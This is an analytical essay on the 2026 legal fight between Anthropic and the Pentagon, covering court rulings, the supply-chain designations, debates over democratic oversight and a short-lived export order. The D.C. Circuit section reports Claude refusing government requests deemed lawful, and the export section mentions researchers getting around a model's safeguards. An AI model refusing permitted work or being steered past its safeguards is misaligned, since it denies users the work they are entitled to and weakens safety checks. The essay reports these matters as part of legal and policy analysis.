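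Lin also had to explain why Anthropic's case differed from one that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above her, had decided earlier in 2026. The Ninth Circuit had rejected a retaliation claim by a federal workers' union, although talking points issued with the order the union challenged contained hostile remarks about unions. It found that the government had real security reasons and would have issued the order regardless. In Anthropic's case, Lin wrote, the hostile language was in the orders themselves, and the government had shown no legitimate security reason for such broad measures.

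### Due process and Section 3252

Lin found two further faults that do not depend on motive. The first was that the government gave Anthropic no proper chance to respond before punishing it. The Fifth Amendment guarantees due process when the government damages someone's reputation and also takes away a legal right or benefit. In 1971 the Supreme Court applied this principle to a Wisconsin practice of posting the names of "excessive" drinkers, after which nobody could sell them alcohol. Nine days before Lin's ruling, the D.C. Circuit applied it to Hesai, a Chinese firm that became ineligible for certain government contracts when the Pentagon listed it as a "Chinese military company".

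Anthropic had likewise lost its reputation and its right to compete for federal work. The government can sometimes act first and hold a hearing later, as when it freezes a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. Lin found no such urgency here. She also thought a hearing would have made a difference, because Michael mainly feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a battle, and Anthropic could easily have corrected that misunderstanding of the technology.

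The second fault was that Anthropic did not fit the statute. Lin read Section 3252 as aimed at covert acts and hacking, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. She observed that many suppliers of military software could slip something harmful into an update. Anthropic differed from them only in that it had asked questions and publicly explained its refusal.

The procedure was also defective. Hegseth had to explain to Congress what less drastic measures he had considered, but his six letters to congressional committees were identical and discussed none. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was then negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

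The government's explanation then changed in court. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk of future updates. Lin concluded that the official security reasons appeared to be a pretext for punishing criticism. She did not find that the Pentagon was serving one of Anthropic's commercial rivals.

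Hegseth's contractor ban was the easiest part of the case because the government conceded that he had no legal authority to impose it. But the government had refused to agree to an order blocking the ban.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and she cleared several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. She also repeated that the Pentagon could lawfully stop doing business with Anthropic. But CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that she barred the administration from enforcing the challenged measures, and in her order she refused even a seven-day delay.

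The reaction did not divide neatly by party. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, written for the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, criticised officials for making flimsy allegations and for attacking a company on social media. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agreed with Lin that an appeal to national security can't end judicial review. But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a crucial AI supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". His objection is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a much weaker justification for the contractor ban.

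### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion, and Rao joined it.

The majority gave the Pentagon wide latitude. According to CCIA, Katsas held that courts owe the Defense Department "more deference" on national security judgments. A deferential judge asks whether a reasonable official could have reached the decision, even if the judge would have decided differently. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by that standard, Katsas found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems was a risk the statute covers. He thought the president and the secretary had the authority to decide how to balance the competing risks.

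Katsas then had to decide what counts as a supply chain risk. The definition in Section 4713 resembles the one in Section 3252, but it isn't limited to an "adversary", and its list of dangers ends with "otherwise manipulate" where the older statute has "otherwise subvert". Katsas gave the words their ordinary meanings: to "manipulate" something is to arrange, operate or control it skilfully, and to "deny" something is to decline to allow it. Neither requires a bad motive or secrecy, and he wrote that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

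On this reading, the government did not need to show that Anthropic was a saboteur. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Katsas's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". It feared that Anthropic would stop Claude from performing tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once blocked requests from government users, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation overseas.

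This fear is more realistic than the one in Michael's memo. A developer that thinks a use is wrong might well train its next model to refuse it, without malice and perhaps without expecting the customer to object. The Pentagon can keep the old model if its tests catch the change, but Katsas was unwilling to tell the military how much of that risk to accept.

On retaliation, Stanciuc reports that the majority found the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon regarded as essential, not because Anthropic supports more regulation of AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces an April order in which the same judges had hinted at this view, describing Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation.

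The finding about regulation covers only part of the retaliation claim. Lobbying for AI laws and criticising the Pentagon in the press are different kinds of speech, and Michael complained about that criticism in his memo. The government could have punished Anthropic for embarrassing the Pentagon even if it was indifferent to the company's views on regulation.

The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion. Hegseth had skipped the usual advance notice by claiming urgency. Anthropic could ask him to reconsider afterwards, and it received the government's decision by early June, three months after the designation took effect. This seems late for a company that was losing customers while it waited, and the majority's view is hard to reconcile with the same court's demand for earlier notice in the Hesai case. The court had required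 an adequate showing of urgency there, so the majority's view depends largely on whether Hegseth's emergency was real. His six-month phase-out makes that doubtful.

### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with the majority about Section 4713. According to CCIA, she thought Congress had written it to deal with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) similarly reports that Henderson saw the law's history as concerned with hostile states, not with a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. The Clearinghouse's summary mistakenly attributes to her the majority's view that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply chain risk.

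Henderson objected that the majority defined "manipulate" too broadly. If the word covers any control over how a product works, a contractor that can enforce limits the Pentagon dislikes poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. A company whose mapping software stops working when more people use it than the licence allows could be a national security risk on the majority's reading, because it has arranged its product to deny the military a function, even though nobody would call it a saboteur.

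The wording offers some support to both sides. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with "sabotage", and judges often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it, which favours Henderson. But the drafters attached "maliciously" to only one item, the introduction of an unwanted function, which suggests that they did not assume the others involved malice.

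The law's history favours Henderson more clearly, because Congress was worried about Russian and Chinese suppliers when it passed the statute. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats. A statute can apply to cases Congress did not foresee, but Congress probably did not mean to turn ordinary licence terms into grounds for exclusion.

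CCIA describes Henderson's dissent as entirely about the meaning of the statute, and it therefore does not endorse Anthropic's retaliation claim. On her reading, the designation was unlawful whatever Hegseth's motive, so she did not need to decide whether he was punishing speech.

### Do the two rulings conflict?

The courts reviewed different measures, which makes the rulings easier to reconcile than the headlines suggested:

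| Measure | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | Unlawful | Not before the court |
| Hegseth's contractor ban | Unlawful | Not before the court |
| Section 3252 designation | Unlawful | Not before the court |
| Section 4713 designation | Not before the court | Lawful, by 2–1 |

The government can obey both rulings by excluding Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain under Section 4713 without restricting other agencies or contractors' civilian business. The statutes differ, so the same company could meet one definition but not the other. Courts could also find, without contradiction, that the contractor ban was meant to punish Anthropic and that the Section 4713 designation was not.

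The courts' descriptions of Claude are compatible too. Lin was answering the claim that Anthropic could interfere in the middle of a battle, so she emphasised that the two disputed restrictions existed only on paper and that Anthropic can't access a model once the military has installed it. Katsas emphasised that training can make a model refuse requests, which is also true, because he was considering what Anthropic might build into the next version. Lin considered that possibility as well, and thought it could wait for a hearing because the Pentagon decides when to install a new model.

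The rulings conflict on motive. Lin found that Hegseth made the Section 3252 designation to punish public criticism, while Katsas found that he made the Section 4713 designation because of a contract dispute. It is hard to believe that Hegseth had different motives for the two, since he made both on 3 March, about the same company and after the same quarrel.

Much of the disagreement comes from how willing each judge was to question the official reasons. Lin relied on a 2019 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the Trump administration's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it "seems to have been contrived". Just Security contrasts that case with *Hawaii*, in which the court deferred to the president on national security and upheld Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. The Anthropic dispute falls between the two, since officials cited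 national security but left evidence that they had other reasons.

Lin has the better argument about the motive for the broad measures, because the contract dispute doesn't explain their reach. The evidence about the motive for the designations is closer. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas, while Michael's complaints about the press support Lin. The Pentagon may have had both motives, in which case the result depends on whether it would have designated a company that quietly refused the same term. According to Hegseth, no other supplier had ever raised such concerns, so there is no comparable case.

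### Public criticism is not the same as belief

Lin found that the government retaliated against Anthropic's speech, which is a narrower finding than that it targeted effective altruists. Her reasoning would also apply to a company with no EA ties that had criticised the Pentagon in the same newspapers. It would give little help to a company full of effective altruists that had said nothing in public, because that company would not meet the first part of the test.

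Anthropic had also argued that the government discriminated against its viewpoint. That claim was closer to the idea that Anthropic was punished for its beliefs, but Lin did not decide it, because the retaliation claim was enough for Anthropic to win. She described the penalties as based mainly on Anthropic's "critique of the Administration's views", so the content of the speech mattered to her. But Anthropic's criticism was about weapons and surveillance, and did not depend on a belief in AI catastrophe.

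Both courts identified something Anthropic did as the trigger, either speaking publicly or refusing a contract term. The government argued in its defence that officials had tolerated the company's advocacy for years. This counts against the idea that Anthropic's outlook alone was enough to bring on a penalty. Officials who already disliked effective altruism may still have reacted more harshly to criticism from a company they associated with it. A plaintiff only has to show that protected speech was a substantial motive, so Lin had no reason to determine how much Hegseth's dislike of the movement contributed.

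### Rehearing and appeal

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the majority's decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's ruling and earlier rulings by the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic also renewed its complaints about retaliation and the lack of advance notice. The conflict with Lin's ruling is a reason for more judges to review the case, but a California trial judge's ruling does not bind an appeals court in Washington.

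The petition was still undecided on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and appeals courts rarely grant such petitions. If the full court rehears the case, it will normally set aside the panel's judgment, but the designation will stay in force unless the judges suspend it.

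In California, the government appealed against Lin's March injunction on 2 April without asking for an emergency stay. The Ninth Circuit paused that appeal, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Lin's August decision has since superseded the temporary injunction, so the question for the Ninth Circuit is now whether her final ruling was correct. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with her about motive and the D.C. Circuit's ruling stood, two federal appeals courts would disagree about why the government acted, and the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take the case.

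Even a complete victory might not win back much Pentagon business. Constantin reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to finish that month. Lin's order would not have prevented this, because she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

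## Was the pressure on Anthropic accountable oversight or a bid for power?

The courts considered only whether particular measures were lawful. Much of the public argument was about the wider question of whether elected officials were holding a powerful company to account or using the state's powers to make companies afraid to refuse them. Whether a measure was lawful doesn't settle that question, because an official can break the law through haste while trying to protect the country, or pursue a grudge by legal means.

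Oversight is control of a company by officials who answer to voters, under rules that also limit the officials. A bid for power is an attempt to make others obey when those rules don't require it. Each side accused the other of a bid for power. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought Anthropic wanted a veto over the military. Dean Ball, who had drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the supply chain risk designation "attempted corporate murder", as MacCleery (2026) reports in *Defining Moral Reasoning as ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Threatens America’s AI Advantage*.

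### Elected officials and unelected executives

Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters in February 2026 that it was undemocratic for Anthropic to limit military use of its AI. He argued that Congress passes laws, the president signs them, agencies fill in the details, and the military complies, so a company that imposes "a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed" is making a public decision it has no authority to make. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) reports that he still wanted guardrails, but "tuned for military applications".

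Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril makes weapons for the Pentagon, warned that companies that set stricter limits than the law does on whom they work with are building a "corporatocracy", where executives control foreign policy (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*).

Luckey's better argument, which the technology analyst Ben Thompson quotes approvingly in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, is about definitions. A ban on autonomous weapons with an exception for defence requires somebody to decide what counts as autonomous and what counts as defensive. A system might protect a ship that is taking part in an attack, or a carrier group off the coast of a country that regards the Americans as the aggressors. Whoever settles such cases is making military policy, and voters can't remove Dario Amodei the way they can remove a president.

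Ball accepts most of this. He told Klein in *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (2026) that political leaders should decide when autonomous weapons are ready, and that a flat prohibition on them feels more like public policy than a contract term. He concludes that the Pentagon may refuse such terms, in which case the two sides stop doing business, but that the right to decide how the country fights does not include a right to any particular company's product.

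Luckey's broader claim goes too far. It implies that Google acted undemocratically in 2018 when it left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. Luckey is willing to call that undemocratic, but others on his side are not. Thayer, whose America First Policy Institute backed the government in court, accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business".

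Michael's appeal to Congress has a different weakness, which is that "lawful" doesn't mean "approved by Congress". On autonomous weapons, he pointed reporters to regulations that the Defense Department had written for itself, and a department can usually rewrite its own rules.

Surveillance law has a large gap. Ball explained that the legal definition of surveillance often excludes data that the government buys. In practice, a shortage of staff protected people more than any statute did. Ball recalled one intelligence agency's estimate that it would need eight million analysts to process everything it collected in a year. AI can do that work without any change in the law. According to both Klein and MacCleery, the talks finally broke down because the Pentagon wanted to delete a clause that stopped it from using Claude to analyse commercial data bought in bulk. The most contested "lawful use"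 was therefore one that Congress had never deliberately considered.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, written before the designation, Scott Alexander gives another reason for wanting the limit in a contract. He doubts that the department would obey the law, and he expects any abuse to be so highly classified that Anthropic could neither challenge it in court nor mention it. He admits in a footnote that the same secrecy would make the contract hard to enforce. Because Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, the restrictions were weak both as a safeguard and as a veto. Ball said he would not have relied on contract terms at all. In Amodei's place, he might have withheld the technology until Congress passed a law, and said so publicly.

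Nearly everyone in this argument wants Congress to settle the matter. Thompson shares the unease about AI surveillance and calls for new laws and stronger oversight. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that terms of service "cannot and should not map the legal boundaries" of AI in war. Amodei agrees that Congress should set the rules in the long run. In the meantime, the Pentagon wanted every use that no law forbids, while Anthropic refused to sell two of those uses until the law caught up. Those positions can coexist as long as both the buyer and the seller are free to refuse a deal.

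### A private veto

The America First Policy Institute had a narrower and better complaint than Luckey's. It objected to a company staying in the military's systems while keeping its conditions. Leigh Ann O'Neill, the institute's chief legal affairs officer, argued that a company can't sell itself as indispensable to national defence and also decide when the country may use its product. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O’Neill, 2026), she objected to running military operations under a "private permission structure".

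The history of the contract weakens this complaint. According to Ball, Anthropic and the Biden administration agreed on the restrictions in 2024, and the Trump administration expanded the arrangement on the same terms in 2025. Alexander thinks it is perfectly reasonable for the Pentagon not to want its hands tied, "in which case it shouldn't sign contracts tying its hands". A new administration has every right to change its mind about an old agreement, but the government accepted these restrictions twice, which makes them a poor example of a seller seizing control.

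Michael also objected on practical grounds, telling Pirate Wires, "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department." He kept proposing scenarios to Anthropic's negotiators and asking whether the terms would allow them. In one that became famous, the question was whether the military could use an autonomous system to shoot down hypersonic missiles flying towards the United States. Amodei supposedly answered that the Pentagon would have to call him. Klein and Ball had both heard from people in the room that he never said this, and that Anthropic had offered a broad exemption for missile defence. Even so, no list of exceptions can cover every emergency, and a commander would rather not have to consult one.

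Luckey extends the objection to many suppliers. Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying that if each has its own limits, the result is "a patchwork of different regulations". Suppose that five suppliers each rule out a different 2% of the military's lawful operations, more or less at random. An operation that needs all five tools would then satisfy everyone's terms only about 90% of the time, and planners would have to check five sets of definitions to find out.

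This is a real problem, and it grows with the number of suppliers. But it comes from suppliers having different rules, so any common rule would remove it, whether that rule was "all lawful uses" or a statute containing Anthropic's two prohibitions. Luckey also weakened his own case when he told Axios that somebody could probably have won equivalent terms by "talking about it in exactly the right way". If a more tactful company could have had the same limits, the limits can't be intolerable.

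In early March, the administration issued draft guidelines for every AI company that sells to the federal government. MacCleery, who works for the civil rights organisation UnidosUS, reports that companies would have to grant an irrevocable licence for "all legal purposes" for the length of the contract. Asking this of every company is fairer than asking it of one. But Duffy observes that a supplier can enforce a limit on the government only by leaving, and an irrevocable licence would prevent it from leaving until the contract ended.

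### Dependence on a supplier

In January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir, a contractor that supplies Claude to the military, whether the model had played a part in the raid. Anthropic has described the question as routine, but Michael took it as a warning. Ma reports that he wondered what would happen if the software went down or "some refusal happened" in the next operation, and that he raised the concern with Hegseth.

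The raid can't have started the dispute, because the Pentagon had demanded "all lawful uses" the previous autumn. Michael's worry still deserves an answer. An organisation that adopts a model plans its work around it, and replacing the model takes months. The model's maker decides what the next version will refuse. In a crisis, the military might therefore have to accept the maker's limits or do without the model, because it wouldn't have time to find another supplier. O'Neill concludes that the government may treat "uncertainty, conditionality, and private veto claims" as supply chain problems, even if the maker means no harm.

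Alexander replies that the Pentagon should buy from another company. He argues that others make capable models and that connecting one of them to classified systems is merely annoying, so Hegseth "should just do the annoying thing". Michael did so by bringing in OpenAI and xAI and starting work to add Google. He said he wanted all of them because "I need redundancy".

Having several suppliers solves much of the problem. If each has a one-in-twenty chance of failing in a crisis, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is one in 400 with two suppliers and one in 8,000 with three. By this reasoning, the Pentagon would gain by keeping Anthropic as one supplier among several, at least for work that its terms allowed. The calculation does not hold if the suppliers share a restriction, because they would then all refuse the same task. Michael therefore had some reason to insist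 on identical terms before other companies copied Anthropic's.

Ball thinks Anthropic helped create the dependence. It was the company most eager to do national security work, and it moved into classified systems in 2024, when Claude could do little of interest there. No competitor took up this work for about two years. But the Pentagon also chose to rely on a single supplier during that time, and could have paid for a second.

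Ending the contract might not have kept Claude entirely out of military systems, because a subcontractor could bring it back in, and government lawyers gave this as a reason for going further. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California answered that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts worth more than $45,000 with companies the government has barred. That answer is incomplete because the restriction exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include some versions of Claude. The government had a reasonable case for some restriction on contractors' military work, but not on the rest of their business.

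Thompson makes a harsher argument based on power. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson takes the comparison literally and argues that if AI is as important as nuclear weapons, a company that builds it and sets its own conditions is creating a rival to the state. In his view, no government would tolerate that, so Anthropic must either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

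Thompson concedes that present models are nowhere near this powerful. His argument is therefore about the future, and it applies to every frontier developer. It is a much better case for inspecting or licensing the whole industry than for punishing one company over two contract clauses. Neither of his outcomes has happened, since Anthropic kept its restrictions and survived, though with help from Judge Rita Lin's injunction.

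### Are Anthropic's supporters naive or anti-democratic?

Rob Wiblin presents the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the effective altruism movement, so he is not neutral. In *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, recorded on 25 March, Wiblin (2026) tries to answer Thompson and Luckey directly.

Wiblin responds to the charge of naivety by pointing out that a powerful government's bullying of companies isn't acceptable just because it is common and predictable. He also doubts that Thompson has correctly identified the Pentagon's motive. If officials had just concluded that private companies were building something like nuclear weapons, he argues, they would have looked at the whole industry, worried about leaks to China, and asked Congress for new powers, but instead they singled out the company that had done most to warn them.

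Both points rebut anyone who uses Thompson's theory to justify what Hegseth did, but they are weaker support for the view that Anthropic was wise to resist. Wiblin predicted that the company would probably win an injunction, and it did the next day. He also hoped for a precedent that would protect the whole industry from coercion. The result so far is mixed, because the D.C. Circuit later upheld one of the designations on a broad reading of the law. If that reading survives, the Pentagon will have more established authority to exclude suppliers over their terms than it had before the dispute.

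Wiblin answers the democratic charge by arguing that democracy requires voters to choose the leaders who decide on national security, but doesn't require any private person to supply goods for every purpose the government names "on pain of destruction". He is right, and this is the best reply to Luckey's remark about corporatocracy. But it defends a company that gives up the contract, whereas Thayer and O'Neill object to one that wants to keep it on its own conditions. Wiblin disagrees with them little in practice, since he accepts that the Pentagon could reasonably have ended the contract and found a more accommodating supplier.

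Two of his supporting arguments are weaker. One cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which nearly twice as many Americans favoured letting AI companies restrict military use as favoured letting the military use the tools however it wants. The poll rebuts the idea that Anthropic was defying the public, but it doesn't give the company any authority, and Anthropic would presumably have kept its restrictions if the result had been reversed.

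Wiblin also suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits as a check on a less scrupulous successor. A contract is a poor tool for this, and a statute would last longer, because the successor can try to renegotiate a contract, as Hegseth did, or buy from someone else.

### Six tests

General principles about democracy can't settle the matter, because officials did several different things to Anthropic. Six tests help to separate oversight from a bid for power:

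1. **Legal authority.** A law gives officials the power, and they stay within its limits.
2. **Equal treatment.** Companies that behave alike receive the same treatment.
3. **Reasons in advance.** Officials state their objection and let the company answer before they act.
4. **Independent review.** Somebody who doesn't report to those officials can overturn the decision.
5. **Proportion.** The measure uses no more force than its aim needs.
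6. **A role for the legislature.** Elected representatives authorised the measure, or can at least examine and change it.

An official who only wants a reliable supplier gives up little by meeting these tests. One who wants companies to be afraid gives up a great deal, since fear depends on punishment that is hard to predict and harder to appeal against. Incompetence can also produce a failure, and an emergency can excuse one, so a single failure means much less than several together. The results differ by measure:

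| Test | Ending the contract | Ban across all agencies | Contractor boycott | Threat of compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Yes | Doubtful | No | Untested |
| Equal treatment | Mostly | No | No | Partly |
| Reasons in advance | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Independent review | Yes | Only after the fact | Only after the fact | None for a mere threat |
| Proportion | Yes | No | No | Doubtful |
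| Role for the legislature | Partly | No | No | Partly |

### Ending the contract

The Pentagon has wide legal freedom to choose its suppliers. Hegseth's January memorandum applied to every AI vendor, and Michael said he wanted them all on "the same exact terms", although people dispute whether OpenAI's replacement deal was as strict. Anthropic had months of negotiation to learn the Pentagon's objection and answer it, and could have sued for breach if the Pentagon had ended the agreement improperly. Ending the agreement also fits the Pentagon's aim exactly, because a buyer that wants no restrictions can stop buying a product that comes with them.

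Congress played only a small part. It writes the purchasing laws and the defence budget, but the "all lawful uses" policy was Hegseth's. Duffy reports that four senators, including both parties' leaders on the Armed Services Committee, asked the two sides to keep talking. Their letter arrived as the negotiations were about to end.

Most of Anthropic's defenders, including Ball, Alexander and Wiblin, accept this measure. jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon*, an essay scathing about Hegseth, calls a simple cancellation "sort of understandable". But even a cancellation can be unlawful if its purpose is to silence a critic.

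### The ban across all agencies

President Trump's order is harder to defend as oversight. A president has considerable influence over what agencies buy, though Lin found this order unlawful. The government's regular procedure for barring a company from federal work, debarment, gives the company notice and a chance to respond. Trump instead barred a single company in a social media post, without a hearing.

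The ban also affected agencies that were not involved in the dispute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude, the Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to remove it, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access. These restrictions did not give military commanders any more freedom. Six months before the ban, the government's purchasing agency had announced an agreement to offer Claude to all three branches.

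In the ban's favour, it gave some agencies up to six months to wind down their use and did not apply to private companies. *AI 158 The Department of War*, Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly review, describes it as Trump's attempt to calm the dispute by "merely" ending federal use. Even if that is right, the ban was mild only in comparison with the measure Hegseth announced an hour later.

Officials' later behaviour suggests they never needed so wide a ban. In April, after Lin had suspended the order, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, were starting to use it. The injunction allowed agencies to use Anthropic's products but didn't require them to.

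### The contractor boycott

Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all commerce with Anthropic fails five of the six tests outright. Independent review came only afterwards, when Lin blocked the order. The government conceded in court that no statute authorised it. Even Thompson, who thinks Anthropic should yield, recognised at once that it went beyond the law and called it "an extreme measure". He noted that Anthropic runs its models on computers owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and that all three have contracts with the department. Taken literally, the order would have made them choose between Anthropic and the military, which might have left Anthropic with nowhere to run Claude.

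Hegseth never withdrew the order, though his defenders could say that he spoke loosely and that Michael soon described a much narrower restriction. The order could also do harm without formal enforcement. Lin observed that the Pentagon could punish a disobedient contractor by quietly declining to hire it again, and several law firms suggested that military contractors reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. If contractors avoid Anthropic out of caution, a court has little to review.

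Congress had been much more careful when it wrote the supply chain laws. *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball works, argues that lawmakers gave the Pentagon substantial power but also set procedures and conditions for using it. According to Duffy, the only earlier public exclusion under the 2018 supply chain law was against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties, and it covered only contracts with the intelligence agencies. Hegseth imposed a far wider penalty on an American company when no Chinese AI developer had received the supply chain risk label.

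The boycott is the best evidence that the pressure was a bid for power. The jasmi.news essay compares it with China's treatment of Jack Ma, the billionaire who vanished from public view after criticising regulators, and argues that Hegseth wanted a spectacle that would frighten other executives. The official who told reporters beforehand that Anthropic would "pay a price" gave the same impression. The essay goes too far in denying that national security had anything to do with the dispute, since Michael's worry about dependence was plausible and the January policy applied to everyone. But that worry doesn't explain why a contractor should stop using Claude in its civilian business.

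### The threat of compulsion

Alexander thinks that using the Defense Production Act would have been less bad than the designation, even though forcing a company to work for the military sounds more authoritarian than refusing to trade with it. Congress passed the Act, and officials who used it would have had to admit openly that they were making unwilling scientists help with surveillance. He calls this embarrassment "the system functioning as intended". A company that received such an order could obey it or refuse openly and accept the penalty.

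It is uncertain whether the act lets the government remove conditions from a product as well as demand the product. Hegseth never invoked it, so no court had to decide. It is also unclear how much he was asking for. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, so an order to delete them might have changed only its wording. If Claude had then refused a task, the government might have demanded that Anthropic train a different model, which would be a far greater intrusion on the company and its staff.

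If the military depends on one supplier in the middle of an operation and has no substitute ready, briefly compelling that supplier to keep providing the product would address the fear of sudden loss better than expelling it. But Amodei had already offered to keep Claude running while the Pentagon moved to a competitor, so this need didn't exist in February. Hegseth also threatened compulsion to get the restrictions removed, not just to cover a transition.

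Hegseth told Anthropic what he wanted and gave it three days to agree, which was more notice than the company got of the all-agency ban. But he never issued an order, so he never had to justify in writing why the company should be forced to comply, and Anthropic had no order to challenge in court.

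## Did effective altruists ask for the powers used against Anthropic?

During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on X that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it. His charge has some basis. In 2023 an Open Philanthropy official who also sat on Anthropic's board suggested controlling the export of frontier AI models, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed such controls on Anthropic. The main EA-linked proposals contain nothing like the supply chain designations, though one legal memo came close to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's contractor boycott.

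### Wiblin's answer

Rob Wiblin has called for more oversight of frontier developers for years, so the charge that effective altruists asked for these powers applies to him. In his March podcast, Wiblin replies that Andreessen puts many separate questions on a single scale, from less government control to more. Someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes to let people pass. Similarly, wanting the government to oversee how companies train AI doesn't commit anyone to helping it with mass surveillance.

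This resolves the supposed contradiction. Wiblin also raises a harder case, in which someone thinks cities should decide on zoning but lives under a mayor who blocks all new housing. He thinks it is reasonable to weigh the process against the result. But anyone who argued for giving mayors that power should have considered what a bad mayor would do with it. Wiblin's reply to the charge of hypocrisy doesn't answer this criticism of their foresight.

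He was also speaking when the dispute was about a military contract. In June the government stopped a model's release on safety grounds, which is much closer to what advocates of AI regulation had wanted.

### Amodei's essay and the export order

On 10 June 2026 Dario Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. His essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, appeared alongside Anthropic's legislative framework. He explained that Anthropic had previously asked only that companies disclose their tests, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take and detailed rules might have missed the real ones. Then its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Amodei now wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies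 aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each frontier model, and the government could block or reverse its release. He limited this power to four kinds of danger and asked for safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

Two days later the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular activity. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. That included its own foreign employees, because US export rules can treat showing controlled software to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could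 not reliably check its users' nationalities.

The department published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic later said officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) adds that Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and also present in other models. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

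Spencer Fane's *When the models move faster than the rules* notes that President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June creating a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Ten days later his administration imposed a mandatory export order. It withdrew that order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), so the restriction lasted 18 days.

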